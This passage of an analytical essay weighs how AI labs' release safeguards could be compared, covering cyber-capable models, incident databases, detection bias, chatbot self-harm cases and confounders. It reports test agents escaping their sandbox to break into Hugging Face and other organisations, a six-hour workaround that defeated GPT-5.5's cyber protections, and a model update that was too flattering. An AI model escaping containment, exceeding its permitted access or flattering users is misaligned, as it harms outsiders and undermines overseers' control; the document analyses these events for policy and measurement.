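| AISI's GPT-5.5 results, 30 April | 68.6% | 71.4% | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| AISI's update, May | – | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Mythos's expert score fell by more than four points between two reports, more than the gap between the labs. Its results on the simulated attack doubled for a different reason, which is that AISI had received a newer *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved later in its development. The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

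In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It concluded that the early Mythos checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, but that Anthropic's partners had received the stronger one. The claim that the two labs' models were equal therefore rested partly on tests of a version of Mythos that the partners weren't using.

The extra runs alone wouldn't settle the matter, since the intervals for 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 still overlap. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index. On that index, the released Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Many of the tests first used to compare the models were too easy, and when two models score close to the maximum, the test can hide a large difference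 in ability. The difference reappeared when researchers introduced harder tests.

The gap also depends on the skill. Finding a flaw in software is different from *exploit development*, working out how to use the flaw to break in. Epoch AI judged Mythos much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits but was less sure about its lead in finding flaws. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.5 are consistent with these findings. The model searched for flaws in widely used software over several days and found credible leads, but never turned one into a complete working attack by itself.

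Exploit development probably matters more than discovering flaws when comparing misuse, because attackers don't always need to find new flaws. They can read about published ones and look for machines whose owners haven't installed the fix. The systems aren't well matched in exploit development.

A poor match can still be informative if the direction of the error is known. The vetted model was the more dangerous one. If it still led to fewer attacks, lower ability couldn't be the explanation, and the case for vetting would be stronger than with a perfect match. If it led to more attacks, nobody could tell whether the vetting or the model's greater ability was responsible.

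### Attacks and repairs after the two releases

Vetted access to Mythos failed on the first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since Anthropic announced it. They got in partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly didn't use Mythos for cyberattacks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

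David Lindner, head of security at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen. Anthropic had approved about 40 companies, but thousands of people inside them probably had access. A count of approved organisations can therefore greatly understate how many people could misuse a model or give someone else access.

It isn't established whether anyone used GPT-5.5 in a real attack that spring. According to Epoch AI's summary, sceptics of Anthropic's warnings pointed out that GPT-5.5 was about as capable and that its launch hadn't led to a catastrophe. That is a very low standard, since a model could help with hundreds of ordinary break-ins without causing one. In OpenAI's 7 May announcement, an executive at Snyk, a security company working with OpenAI, said attackers were already using frontier models as weapons, but didn't say which ones.

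The defensive results are much better documented, at least for Mythos. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, the company's roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. People checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but agreed with the severity rating for only 1,094. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 by then. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

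These totals measure the whole programme, including partners' money and staff time. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws published by 21 large organisations in May was 262% above their 2025 baseline. It warned that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on the search. OpenAI wrote that testers had used GPT-5.5-Cyber to confirm serious flaws and that it would give details later, so there is no OpenAI total to compare with Anthropic's.

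### Could anyone have seen a difference in attacks?

The two releases overlapped for only 47 days, from GPT-5.5's launch on 23 April to 9 June, when Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5. Conditions changed even during that period, as Anthropic announced on 2 June that it would admit about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Serious attacks that investigators can publicly trace to a particular model are rare, so comparing two releases takes a long period of observation. If both releases led to attacks at the same rate, each traced attack would be equally likely to involve either model. Five attacks with GPT-5.5 and none with Mythos would be weak evidence of a difference, because a five-to-nil split in one direction or the other happens by chance once in 16 times. A six-to-nil split happens once in 32 times, which just passes the usual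 5% threshold. Reaching that threshold would therefore take at least six traced attacks in under seven weeks, all with the same model.

Seeing no traced attacks in 47 days would prove little. If three were expected in that time, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none, so a clean record is compatible with a rate of up to about 23 traced attacks a year. If investigators trace only one attack in ten to the model behind it, the true rate could be as high as about 230 a year.

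Delays shorten the window further. A victim may take weeks to notice a break-in, and working out which model the attacker used takes longer, if it is possible at all. Helpful findings are also delayed, because security researchers conventionally wait up to 90 days before publishing a flaw. GPT-5.5 also had far more users than Mythos, so more attacks wouldn't necessarily mean a higher rate per user.

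The releases also affected each other. When Mozilla fixed a flaw that Mythos had found, it protected Firefox users from attackers using any model, including GPT-5.5. Project Glasswing may therefore have reduced the harm that GPT-5.5 could do, and someone who simply compared the two releases would credit that reduction to OpenAI's safeguards. The releases also had some defenders in common, such as Cisco, which was a launch partner of Project Glasswing and also worked with OpenAI.

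We therefore can't tell from the spring of 2026 whether vetting prevented more attacks than OpenAI's safeguards did. A large wave of attacks traced to GPT-5.5 would have been informative, but a few quiet weeks would look much the same whether the safeguards were excellent or mediocre.

### A head start or wider access

Anthropic argued that other companies would soon have similar models, so a restricted release would let the people who maintain important software find and fix flaws in that software first. It added in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. The software developer Simon Willison found the restriction reasonable in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

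OpenAI argued that these abilities would spread anyway and that the best response was to give them to as many defenders as possible. It didn't want to decide centrally who could defend themselves. Its system card describes several protections for the general release. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to refuse clearly harmful requests. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model checks those and blocks dangerous replies. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that keep causing concern. Verified defenders can apply for a setting with fewer blocks.

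Anthropic's head start with Mythos was probably shorter than the company had forecast and longer than the first headlines suggested. Anthropic had expected a rival to need six to 18 months to release a comparable model, but Schneier noted in May that one was already generally available. Epoch AI later put the released Mythos around four months of normal progress ahead of GPT-5.5.

A head start also helps only if the fixes arrive in time. Maintainers had fixed just 14% of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. More access to the model wouldn't have helped much, because too few people were available to write and check repairs. Companies that fix their own code have an easier time. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic security product fixed over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that was generally available. This supports OpenAI's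 case for broad defensive access, and Anthropic itself wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools.

OpenAI's weak point was the reliability of its safeguards. AISI's experts spent six hours developing a general way around GPT-5.5's cyber protections, and it worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then strengthened the protections, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Outside experts tested that version separately, and it blocked every serious workaround they had found and verified. AISI's result shows that skilled people could defeat the earlier version, but not how many criminals have that skill or whether OpenAI would have noticed and banned them.

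I would not treat the unauthorised access to Mythos as equivalent to AISI's workaround either.

One incident was a real breach by people who reportedly did no damage, and the other was a controlled test by people whose job was to break the system. Counting each as one failure would not show which release was safer.

### One model released in two ways

If a lab releases the same model twice, there is no need to match the two systems on ability. Anthropic began doing this in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, for wider release with added safeguards. A US government directive soon suspended access to both. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the November versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. Fable's safeguards block or limit its performance in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology.

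With such a pair, differences in test scores show the effect of the safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered the safeguards, so on this test they lowered performance for legitimate users by less than one percentage point.

Differences in real misuse would be much harder to interpret, because the two versions have different users. For example, one in 10,000 Fable users might want to attack someone, but only one in 100,000 Mythos users, because vetting keeps most attackers out. If Fable's safeguards then stop 90% of attackers and Mythos stops none, both versions have one successful attacker per 100,000 users. A researcher who compared these rates would wrongly conclude that the safeguards make no difference.

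The two releases also differ in more than vetting and filters. Mythos customers must by default let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, and people who know they have been identified may behave more carefully. At best, the pair allows a comparison of two whole release approaches for one model.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a similar set of releases, with three levels: ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with fewer blocks for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to be much more capable. In OpenAI's examples, the ordinary version refuses to demonstrate how a published flaw works, and the version for verified defenders complies. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber will try the demonstration on a live system.

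These matches matter more as the models improve. On CyScenarioBench, a test of long, multi-stage attacks, Mythos Preview scored 29.2%, according to Epoch AI, and GPT-5.5 scored 26%. By November, Anthropic had reported scores of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, more than twice the score of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. Open-weight models have also been catching up.

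Scores from tests with the same name aren't always comparable. Epoch AI confirmed with the test's developer in June that the labs' scores were comparable, but according to Anthropic's November page, each lab's scores come from different tasks. The 15-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber may therefore be partly due to differences in question difficulty.

Researchers can deal with the difference in users by following the same people as they move between versions. When a security team gains verified access to GPT-5.5, its staff and model stay the same and only the restrictions change. This could show how much legitimate work the ordinary safeguards were blocking. It would show much less about how many attacks they prevent, because few attackers apply for verification and those who do should be turned away.

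## Counting incidents and dividing by use

Attacks that investigators can trace to a particular model are too rare to show which lab's safeguards work better. There are more records of other kinds of harm. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged three public databases and found 9,001 AI incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Counting these incidents by company isn't enough to show which lab is the most careless, because the lab with the most entries may just have the most users or get the most press coverage.

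### What the databases contain

The three databases are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They differ in what they count and how they find it. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) gives the AIAAIC figure below, and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives the other two.

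| Database | What it counts | How entries arrive | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment | Contributors send in reports, mostly news articles, and editors review them | 1,460 incidents in mid-2026 |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies | Anyone can submit one, and editors review it | 905 entries in May 2024 |
| OECD monitor | Harm, with potential harm listed separately as "hazards" | Language models sort clusters of news stories | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in mid-2026 |

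A lab's total can change just because databases define an incident differently. AIAAIC lists Adobe's training of its image generator on competitors' images, which Agarwal and Nene note may not count as an incident under other definitions. A company with a bad reputation on copyright could have many entries in one database and few in another.

The OECD monitor tends to count the same event more than once. It groups news stories in a four-day window, so an article about a lawsuit can become a new incident if it appears a week after the first report. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases from 2025 that involved chatbots and self-harm, and found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three cases remained.

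The AIID has human editors and fewer duplicates, but it depends on a small group of people. By mid-2026, 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Agarwal and Nene found in 2024 that four named people had reported about half of its incidents, and that the top sources were American and European news outlets. If one of those four had become more interested in chatbots than in self-driving cars, the totals for both industries could have shifted.

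### Six filters between a harm and a database

Suppose a criminal uses a downloaded language model to write emails that trick a retired teacher out of her savings. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that such an event must pass to become a database entry:

1. **Detection:** the teacher has to realise that someone has cheated her.
2. **Attribution:** she or an investigator has to work out that an AI system wrote the emails.
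3. **Recording:** someone has to make a record, such as a police report, and keep it.
4. **Disclosure:** the record has to reach a person who will report it, such as a journalist.
5. **Capture:** a contributor or an automated search has to find the report.
6. **Scope:** the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

Losses compound across the six filters. If 80% of incidents pass each filter, about 26% reach the database, but if only 50% pass each one, fewer than 2% do. A moderate difference at every filter therefore makes one kind of incident about 17 times as likely to appear as another.

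Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to record sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers, especially when AI is obviously involved. They expect databases to miss slow or widely spread harm, particularly when it affects people who can't easily sue or get a journalist's attention.

Whether an incident can be traced to a particular model is probably the most important filter when comparing release choices. When ChatGPT gives a shocking answer, the user can take a screenshot showing the product's name. The teacher's emails don't carry a product name, and even if the police suspect AI, they may never learn which model the criminal downloaded.

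### From a count to a rate

The number of entries depends on three quantities:

**recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of use × chance of being recorded**

Someone comparing safeguards wants to know the harm per unit of use. The databases supply only the number of incidents, so the usage figures needed to calculate that rate must come from another source.

In an invented example, Lab A has 20 recorded incidents and 900 million users, and Lab B has four incidents and 30 million users. Lab A has five times as many incidents as Lab B, but its rate per user is one-sixth as high.

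| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 4 |
| Users | 900 million | 30 million |
| Recorded incidents per 100 million users | 2.2 | 13.3 |
| Assumed chance of being recorded | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
| Actual incidents | 40 | 40 |
| Actual incidents per 100 million users | 4.4 | 133 |

Lab B's recorded rate is six times Lab A's. If databases record half of Lab A's incidents but only a tenth of Lab B's, Lab B's real rate is thirty times Lab A's. If instead Lab B's incidents are six times as likely as Lab A's to be recorded, the real rates are equal. An analyst who doesn't know what share of each lab's incidents is recorded can't tell which lab is safer.

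Chance could also have affected the comparison, since Lab B has only four incidents. Even if the databases had recorded every incident, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the labs would run from about 1.5 to 18.

Users may also be the wrong unit. If Lab B runs a companion app and its users chat for six times as long as the other lab's, both labs have the same number of recorded incidents per hour. The best unit depends on how the harm happens. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot went wrong mainly in long sessions, so the number of users would have been a poor measure of the risk. For fake images, the number of images generated would be a better unit than users or hours.

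### What happened when researchers could check

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which researchers can check news-based incident counts. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and, once a year, the total distance driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared those reports with the AIID, using health agencies' methods for incomplete case counts.

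They found 75 self-driving incidents in the AIID between July 2014 and February 2025. They then compared the AIID with the official reports month by month from 2019. The AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while the official reports had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly and 0 would mean they were unrelated. News stories often appear late, but allowing for a two-month delay raised the correlation only to 0.20, which could still be due to chance.

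The researchers also assigned each month a phase, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", as a health agency might in an epidemic. The phases based on the AIID and on the collision reports matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The news-based count was therefore almost useless for telling whether collisions were becoming more common.

This test was a somewhat unfair measure of the AIID. Its 75 incidents included crashes outside California and Teslas with a human supervising, neither of which belongs in the state's figures for autonomous testing. The official reports also include minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. The number of news stories might track deaths and serious injuries more closely than collisions in general.

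Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of AIID incidents stayed about the same, while the number per million miles tended to fall. The decline was small enough to be due to chance.

Nobody has an equivalent of miles driven for downloadable software. Abraham and colleagues also studied 296 incidents involving deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. As a proxy for use, they counted how many people had "starred" eight popular deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, and gave older stars less weight. A star shows that someone noticed a tool, but not how many fake videos, if any, that person made with it.

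The difference also affects what people can learn after an incident. When an Uber test car killed someone in 2018, the company suspended its autonomous driving, so everyone knew its exposure had fallen to zero. No one can recall the copies of a deepfake tool or find out how many people still use them.

### Labs that look for misuse find more of it

A company that hosts its model can publish what it finds in its logs, but a company that publishes weights has no logs from the downloaded copies and so has nothing comparable to report. The release choice itself therefore causes detection bias. If we counted misuse reports, hosted models would look dangerous and downloadable ones almost harmless, whatever people were actually doing with them.

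Detection effort also affects comparisons between hosted systems. Lab A might ban 10,000 accounts because it has many criminals among its users, while Lab B bans 500 because it employs only a few people to look for them. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they tried to measure whether AI was becoming safer per unit of use. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, they warn that companies that invest more in detection find more violations.

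The report built an index of incidents and an index of use for 2023 to 2025. The incident index combined entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as counts of banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combined users, messages, business spending and the amount of text that models processed. The incident index rose to 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index to about 19 times, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by just over 80%. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and the report argues that insurers can cover these risks, so a falling ratio helps its case.

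The direction is plausible, but the size of the drop means little. The index counts harms that happened, harms that a company prevented and harms that a plaintiff alleged together. When the researchers left out the AIID and the lawsuits, incidents rose to 146 times their starting level instead of 3.8 times. They attributed the difference to missing data from 2023, which is probably right, but the result still depends heavily on which sources are included.

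The one comparison within a single company is less encouraging. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about an eighth. Harm per message may have fallen faster than this ratio if OpenAI was also getting better at finding harm. The researchers excluded the shared chat links that OpenAI removed in bulk in 2024 because it was dropping the feature. Those removals made up over 80% of the actions OpenAI took on its own initiative that year, and including them could have distorted the whole series.

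A fairer method would be to check a random sample of conversations from each system, with the same instructions and effort. Meta's researchers did something like this when they paid raters to judge a sample of BlenderBot 3's messages. Outsiders can't do this for most products because they don't have the conversations.

### Do companies report their own incidents?

US companies that sell shares to the public must disclose important risks to investors in their filings, and they can be sued for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether these filings could fill the gaps in news coverage by matching incidents to 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used language models to label the type of risk in each incident and each relevant passage, then checked samples against a human coder, who mostly agreed.

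For 1,901 incidents, the company involved had filings from both before and after the event. In half of these cases, the company did not mention that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. They reported the incident itself in 33 cases, or 1.7%.

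This study's standard for a match is low. A warning that "our AI may produce inaccurate content" would cover thousands of possible failures without indicating that any of them had happened.

Companies' disclosure habits also changed quickly. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that a company never mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. A researcher who counted warnings in filings would see what looked like a steep rise in AI risk over those years, but much of the change was in what companies chose to write.

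Filings are especially unhelpful for comparing the leading labs. The study had to leave out private companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, even though OpenAI had more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. Anyone comparing ChatGPT with Google's Gemini in this way would have filings only from Alphabet.

### Suicide and self-harm

Some of the most serious allegations against chatbots concern people who killed or harmed themselves after long conversations with one. Many of the best-known cases involve teenagers. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children and AI of all kinds, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. Two researchers labelled each incident with the main harm to the child and the main thing that went wrong.

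The researchers labelled 69 incidents as self-harm. In 146 incidents, the main failure was that a child relied too much on an AI system or that the system's design misleadingly made it seem human. The researchers warn that these numbers cover reported incidents and don't measure how often children come to harm. Their labels for what had gone wrong were only moderately consistent, so they call those findings provisional.

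Even the number 69 needs care, because each incident could have only one label for harm to the child. In one of the best-known cases, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with invented characters. The researchers labelled the case "loss of life", so the self-harm total doesn't include it.

Lawsuits are another possible measure. Trout and colleagues cite a law firm's report, online by May 2026, of an eighth wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. Mengesha and colleagues cite a January 2026 CNN report that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health. They also report that ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025 and that Character.AI had 45 million monthly users that year.

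Eight suits among ChatGPT's 850 million weekly users is 0.9 per 100 million. If just two of the settled suits against Character.AI were about deaths, its rate would be 4.4 per 100 million monthly users, nearly five times as high. ChatGPT must have more monthly users than weekly ones, so using monthly figures for both would widen the gap.

Adjusting for age could close the gap between the two rates again. Character platforms are popular with teenagers, but neither user total is broken down by age. Suppose that half of Character.AI's users and a tenth of ChatGPT's were teenagers, and that every suit was about a teenager. The rates would then be 8.9 suits per 100 million teenage users for Character.AI and 9.4 for ChatGPT. Those shares are invented, but the public totals don't rule them out.

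The lawsuits and the user counts may also cover different periods. A suit filed in 2026 may concern conversations from a year or two earlier, and ChatGPT had only 140 million weekly users in January 2024. Whether a family sues also depends on things that have little to do with the rate of harm, such as whether they find the conversations, hear that other families have sued, and have a company to sue. If someone ran a downloaded companion model at home, there might be no account for relatives to find, and it would be much less clear whom they could sue.

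A more useful figure than a count of lawsuits is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 850 million users, that would be nearly 1.3 million people a week.

This is a measure of exposure, the number of people in danger who were talking to ChatGPT. Most of them may have been in danger before they opened it, and some may have received good advice. Incident databases don't record people who decided to call a friend after talking to a chatbot, so they can't show whether chatbots cause more deaths than they prevent.

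With so many users, some deaths will follow a conversation by coincidence. If one person in 10,000 died by suicide each year regardless of chatbot use, 85,000 of 850 million users would die that way each year. We can't tell from eight lawsuits whether the number is higher or lower than it would have been without ChatGPT. The individual cases may still be strong, because a court can read the conversations and judge what the chatbot contributed to a particular death.

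### Is the risk per conversation rising or falling?

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that people in the United States sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. By that estimate, exposure tripled, so the risk per conversation rose only if the number of incidents more than tripled.

| Measure of harm | 2024 | 2025 | Harm per conversation |
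|---|---|---|---|
| All matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | Doubled |
| AIID entries about individual people | 2 | 6 | Unchanged |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | Down 44% |

The AIID entries for 2025 included six individual cases, three safety tests and three general reports. More journalists and researchers were looking at the problem by then, so the doubling in the top row is weak evidence that chatbots had become more dangerous.

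The researchers preferred the estimate in the bottom row and concluded that harm per conversation had probably fallen. But the entire fall comes from OpenAI's own tests. Based on those tests, the researchers assumed that ChatGPT gave an undesirable response in 60% of relevant conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They applied these figures to every other chatbot, including character apps that work quite differently. Google hadn't published an equivalent of OpenAI's 0.15% for Gemini, so the researchers had little choice.

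OpenAI had also run its tests on conversations it described as challenging. Its models probably did better in ordinary ones, so the estimate of 4 million harmful responses in 2025 is likely too high. The researchers calculated a 59% probability that harm per conversation had fallen while use grew, and a 10% probability that both had risen. In the remaining cases, they couldn't tell.

I trust the direction of OpenAI's improvement more than the totals. We still can't rank ChatGPT against Character.AI or say which safeguard caused the improvement. To do that, we would need both companies to publish the number of at-risk conversations by age, and someone independent to judge a random sample of the replies.

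### A serious incident before release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a test of hacking skills inside what was meant to be a sealed environment. Without being told to, they got out, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for help with the test.

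Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems.

This incident belongs in a database, but it isn't evidence about OpenAI's release choices. The model mainly responsible was a research model for internal use only, and OpenAI was running the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have. No customer had sent a request, and vetting users, banning accounts or filtering ChatGPT's replies couldn't have stopped the incident because none of those measures applied.

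The incident also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, but the agents were using it under test conditions. Their behaviour therefore doesn't show what a customer could have made the public version do. The right denominator for this incident is the number of test runs, not the number of ChatGPT users, and the safeguards that failed were the ones meant to contain and monitor those runs.

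The incident does show that withholding a model from the public doesn't prevent all harm to outsiders, since the research model was fully closed and still broke into another company.

The aftermath also illustrates detection bias. OpenAI staff had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the testing continued. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

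Anthropic then checked its own records and found that its models had broken into three organisations from test environments, starting as early as April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* had listed Meta among the developers that hadn't revealed anything similar, and cautioned that their silence didn't mean nothing had happened. By late August, Axios was reporting that Meta had disclosed a case too. A count of such break-ins made at the start of July would have shown zero for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

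California law wouldn't have supplied the data missing from the table. The state requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but KQED found that the rule covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. OpenAI therefore didn't have to report the break-in, whereas a company testing self-driving cars in California must report a collision within ten days.

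## Identifying the confounders

If every AI lab had to publish its usage and report incidents as promptly as California's self-driving companies do, the incident rates would be accurate. Comparing two labs could still give the wrong answer about a safeguard's effect, because labs that adopt it differ in other ways from labs that don't.

### Why the raw difference misleads

Take a strict lab that uses a safeguard and a lax lab that doesn't. Three rates matter, all in harms per million uses:

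- S₁ = 6, the strict lab's rate with its safeguard
- S₀ = 12, the rate the strict lab would have had without it
- L₀ = 6, the lax lab's rate without the safeguard

Researchers can measure S₁ and L₀. Nobody can measure S₀, because the strict lab did use the safeguard. But subtracting S₀ and adding it back splits the raw difference into two parts:

**S₁ − L₀ = (S₁ − S₀) + (S₀ − L₀)**

The first bracket is the safeguard's effect on the lab that used it. The second is *selection bias*, the difference that would have existed between the labs without the safeguard. The statistics text *Selection Problem* gives the same formula for treatments in general. With the numbers above, the formula becomes 6 − 6 = (6 − 12) + (12 − 6), or 0 = −6 + 6. The safeguard halves the strict lab's harm, but the comparison shows no difference because the lax lab's system was already safer without one.

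The same two measured rates would also fit a useless safeguard (if S₀ were 6) or a harmful one (if S₀ were 4). Counting incidents more carefully wouldn't show which is true, because S₀ describes a situation that never happened.

Random assignment would make S₀ and L₀ equal on average, but only if there were many units to assign. A coin toss between two labs would leave all their other differences in place.

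The safeguard's effect may also vary from lab to lab. Causal Inference: The Mixtape's *Potential Outcomes Causal Model* illustrates this with ten invented cancer patients and a perfect doctor who gives each one whichever treatment will keep them alive longer. Surgery adds an average of 4.4 years to the lives of the five who get it, and would have taken an average of 3.2 years from the five who get chemotherapy. Yet the surgery patients live 7 years on average and the chemotherapy patients 7.4, so comparing the two groups makes surgery look slightly harmful. A lab that chooses safeguards to suit its own product is a bit like that doctor, so even a correct estimate of a safeguard's effect at one lab may not apply to its rival.

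### Six differences between labs

In the worked example, the strict lab had the more dangerous system. This is probably common, because labs put the tightest limits on the models that worry them most. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws for as little as $50 a run. Comparing Mythos with a weaker chatbot that anyone can use would make vetting look less effective than it is. Medical studies have the same problem when the sickest patients get the strongest drug.

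Users can bias the comparison the other way, because people with harmful aims have a reason to pick the least guarded system, which makes safeguards elsewhere look better than they are. In January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks, the company said it had stopped the Grok account on the social network X from editing real people into revealing clothing. Investigators found that the separate Grok app could still make such pictures, so people who wanted them could switch to it, though this doesn't show how many did. A strict system whose reputation deters people with harmful aims will have less deliberate misuse even if its filter would stop none of them.

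Timing matters because labs learn from earlier incidents, both their own and others'. OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that made the model too flattering, and since GPT-5.3 it has run new mental-health tests before release. Someone who compared the two models to judge a different safeguard introduced in between, such as an age check, would credit the age check with whatever the tests achieved. If the stricter release came first, the bias would reverse, because the later, laxer release would benefit from the lessons.

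Incidents also lead to safeguards. OpenAI banned the account of the suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, eight months before the attack, but did not tell the police. After the attack, it promised to strengthen its procedures for notifying them. A table of incidents and safeguards for 2026 would put the shooting and the stronger procedures in the same row, as if the procedures had already been in place and failed.

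Press attention and regulatory pressure can push a lab to add safeguards, and they also make each incident more likely to enter the records (the detection bias that affects all incident counts). Reporters, prosecutors and grieving families, for example, now know to look for ChatGPT logs. If the most closely watched labs also have the most safeguards, those safeguards will look less effective than they are.

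Differences between countries' laws can make safeguards look better or worse than they are. A country that requires a filter may also punish people who make illegal images, and a comparison would attribute both effects to the filter. A country where it is easy to sue will have more recorded cases, which makes its companies' safeguards look worse. Regulators look for different things. The index's main entry for the Chinese company Z.ai is a government agency's complaint that its chatbot collected more data than users had agreed to, whereas the entries for OpenAI are mostly about deaths. Governments can also cut off use, so a lack of incidents during the US suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 wouldn't be evidence that its safeguards worked.

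The product around the model also affects how much harm it can do. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about thirty organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers broke into a few of their targets using Claude Code, a tool that lets the model run commands by itself. A chat page could have advised them but couldn't have carried out the attack. A strict lab that sells such agents may therefore have worse incidents than a lax lab that sells only chat. Grok is an example of the opposite bias. It was part of a social network, where a fake picture could reach an audience at once, so some of the harm that people blame on weak filters may have come from how easy it was to share the results.

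There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out. It helps to write down the likely direction of each before looking at the incident counts, because afterward it is easy to find a confounder that explains away an unwelcome result.

### An outcome the safeguard couldn't affect

Researchers can detect hidden differences by measuring something that the safeguard couldn't have changed, called a *negative control outcome*. *Relative Effectiveness of the MF59®‐Adjuvanted Influenza Vaccine* compared people who had received different flu vaccines, and also counted their hospital stays for injuries, which flu vaccines don't prevent. But in one of the two comparisons, one vaccine seemed to protect people from injuries, which suggests that the groups differed in some other way.

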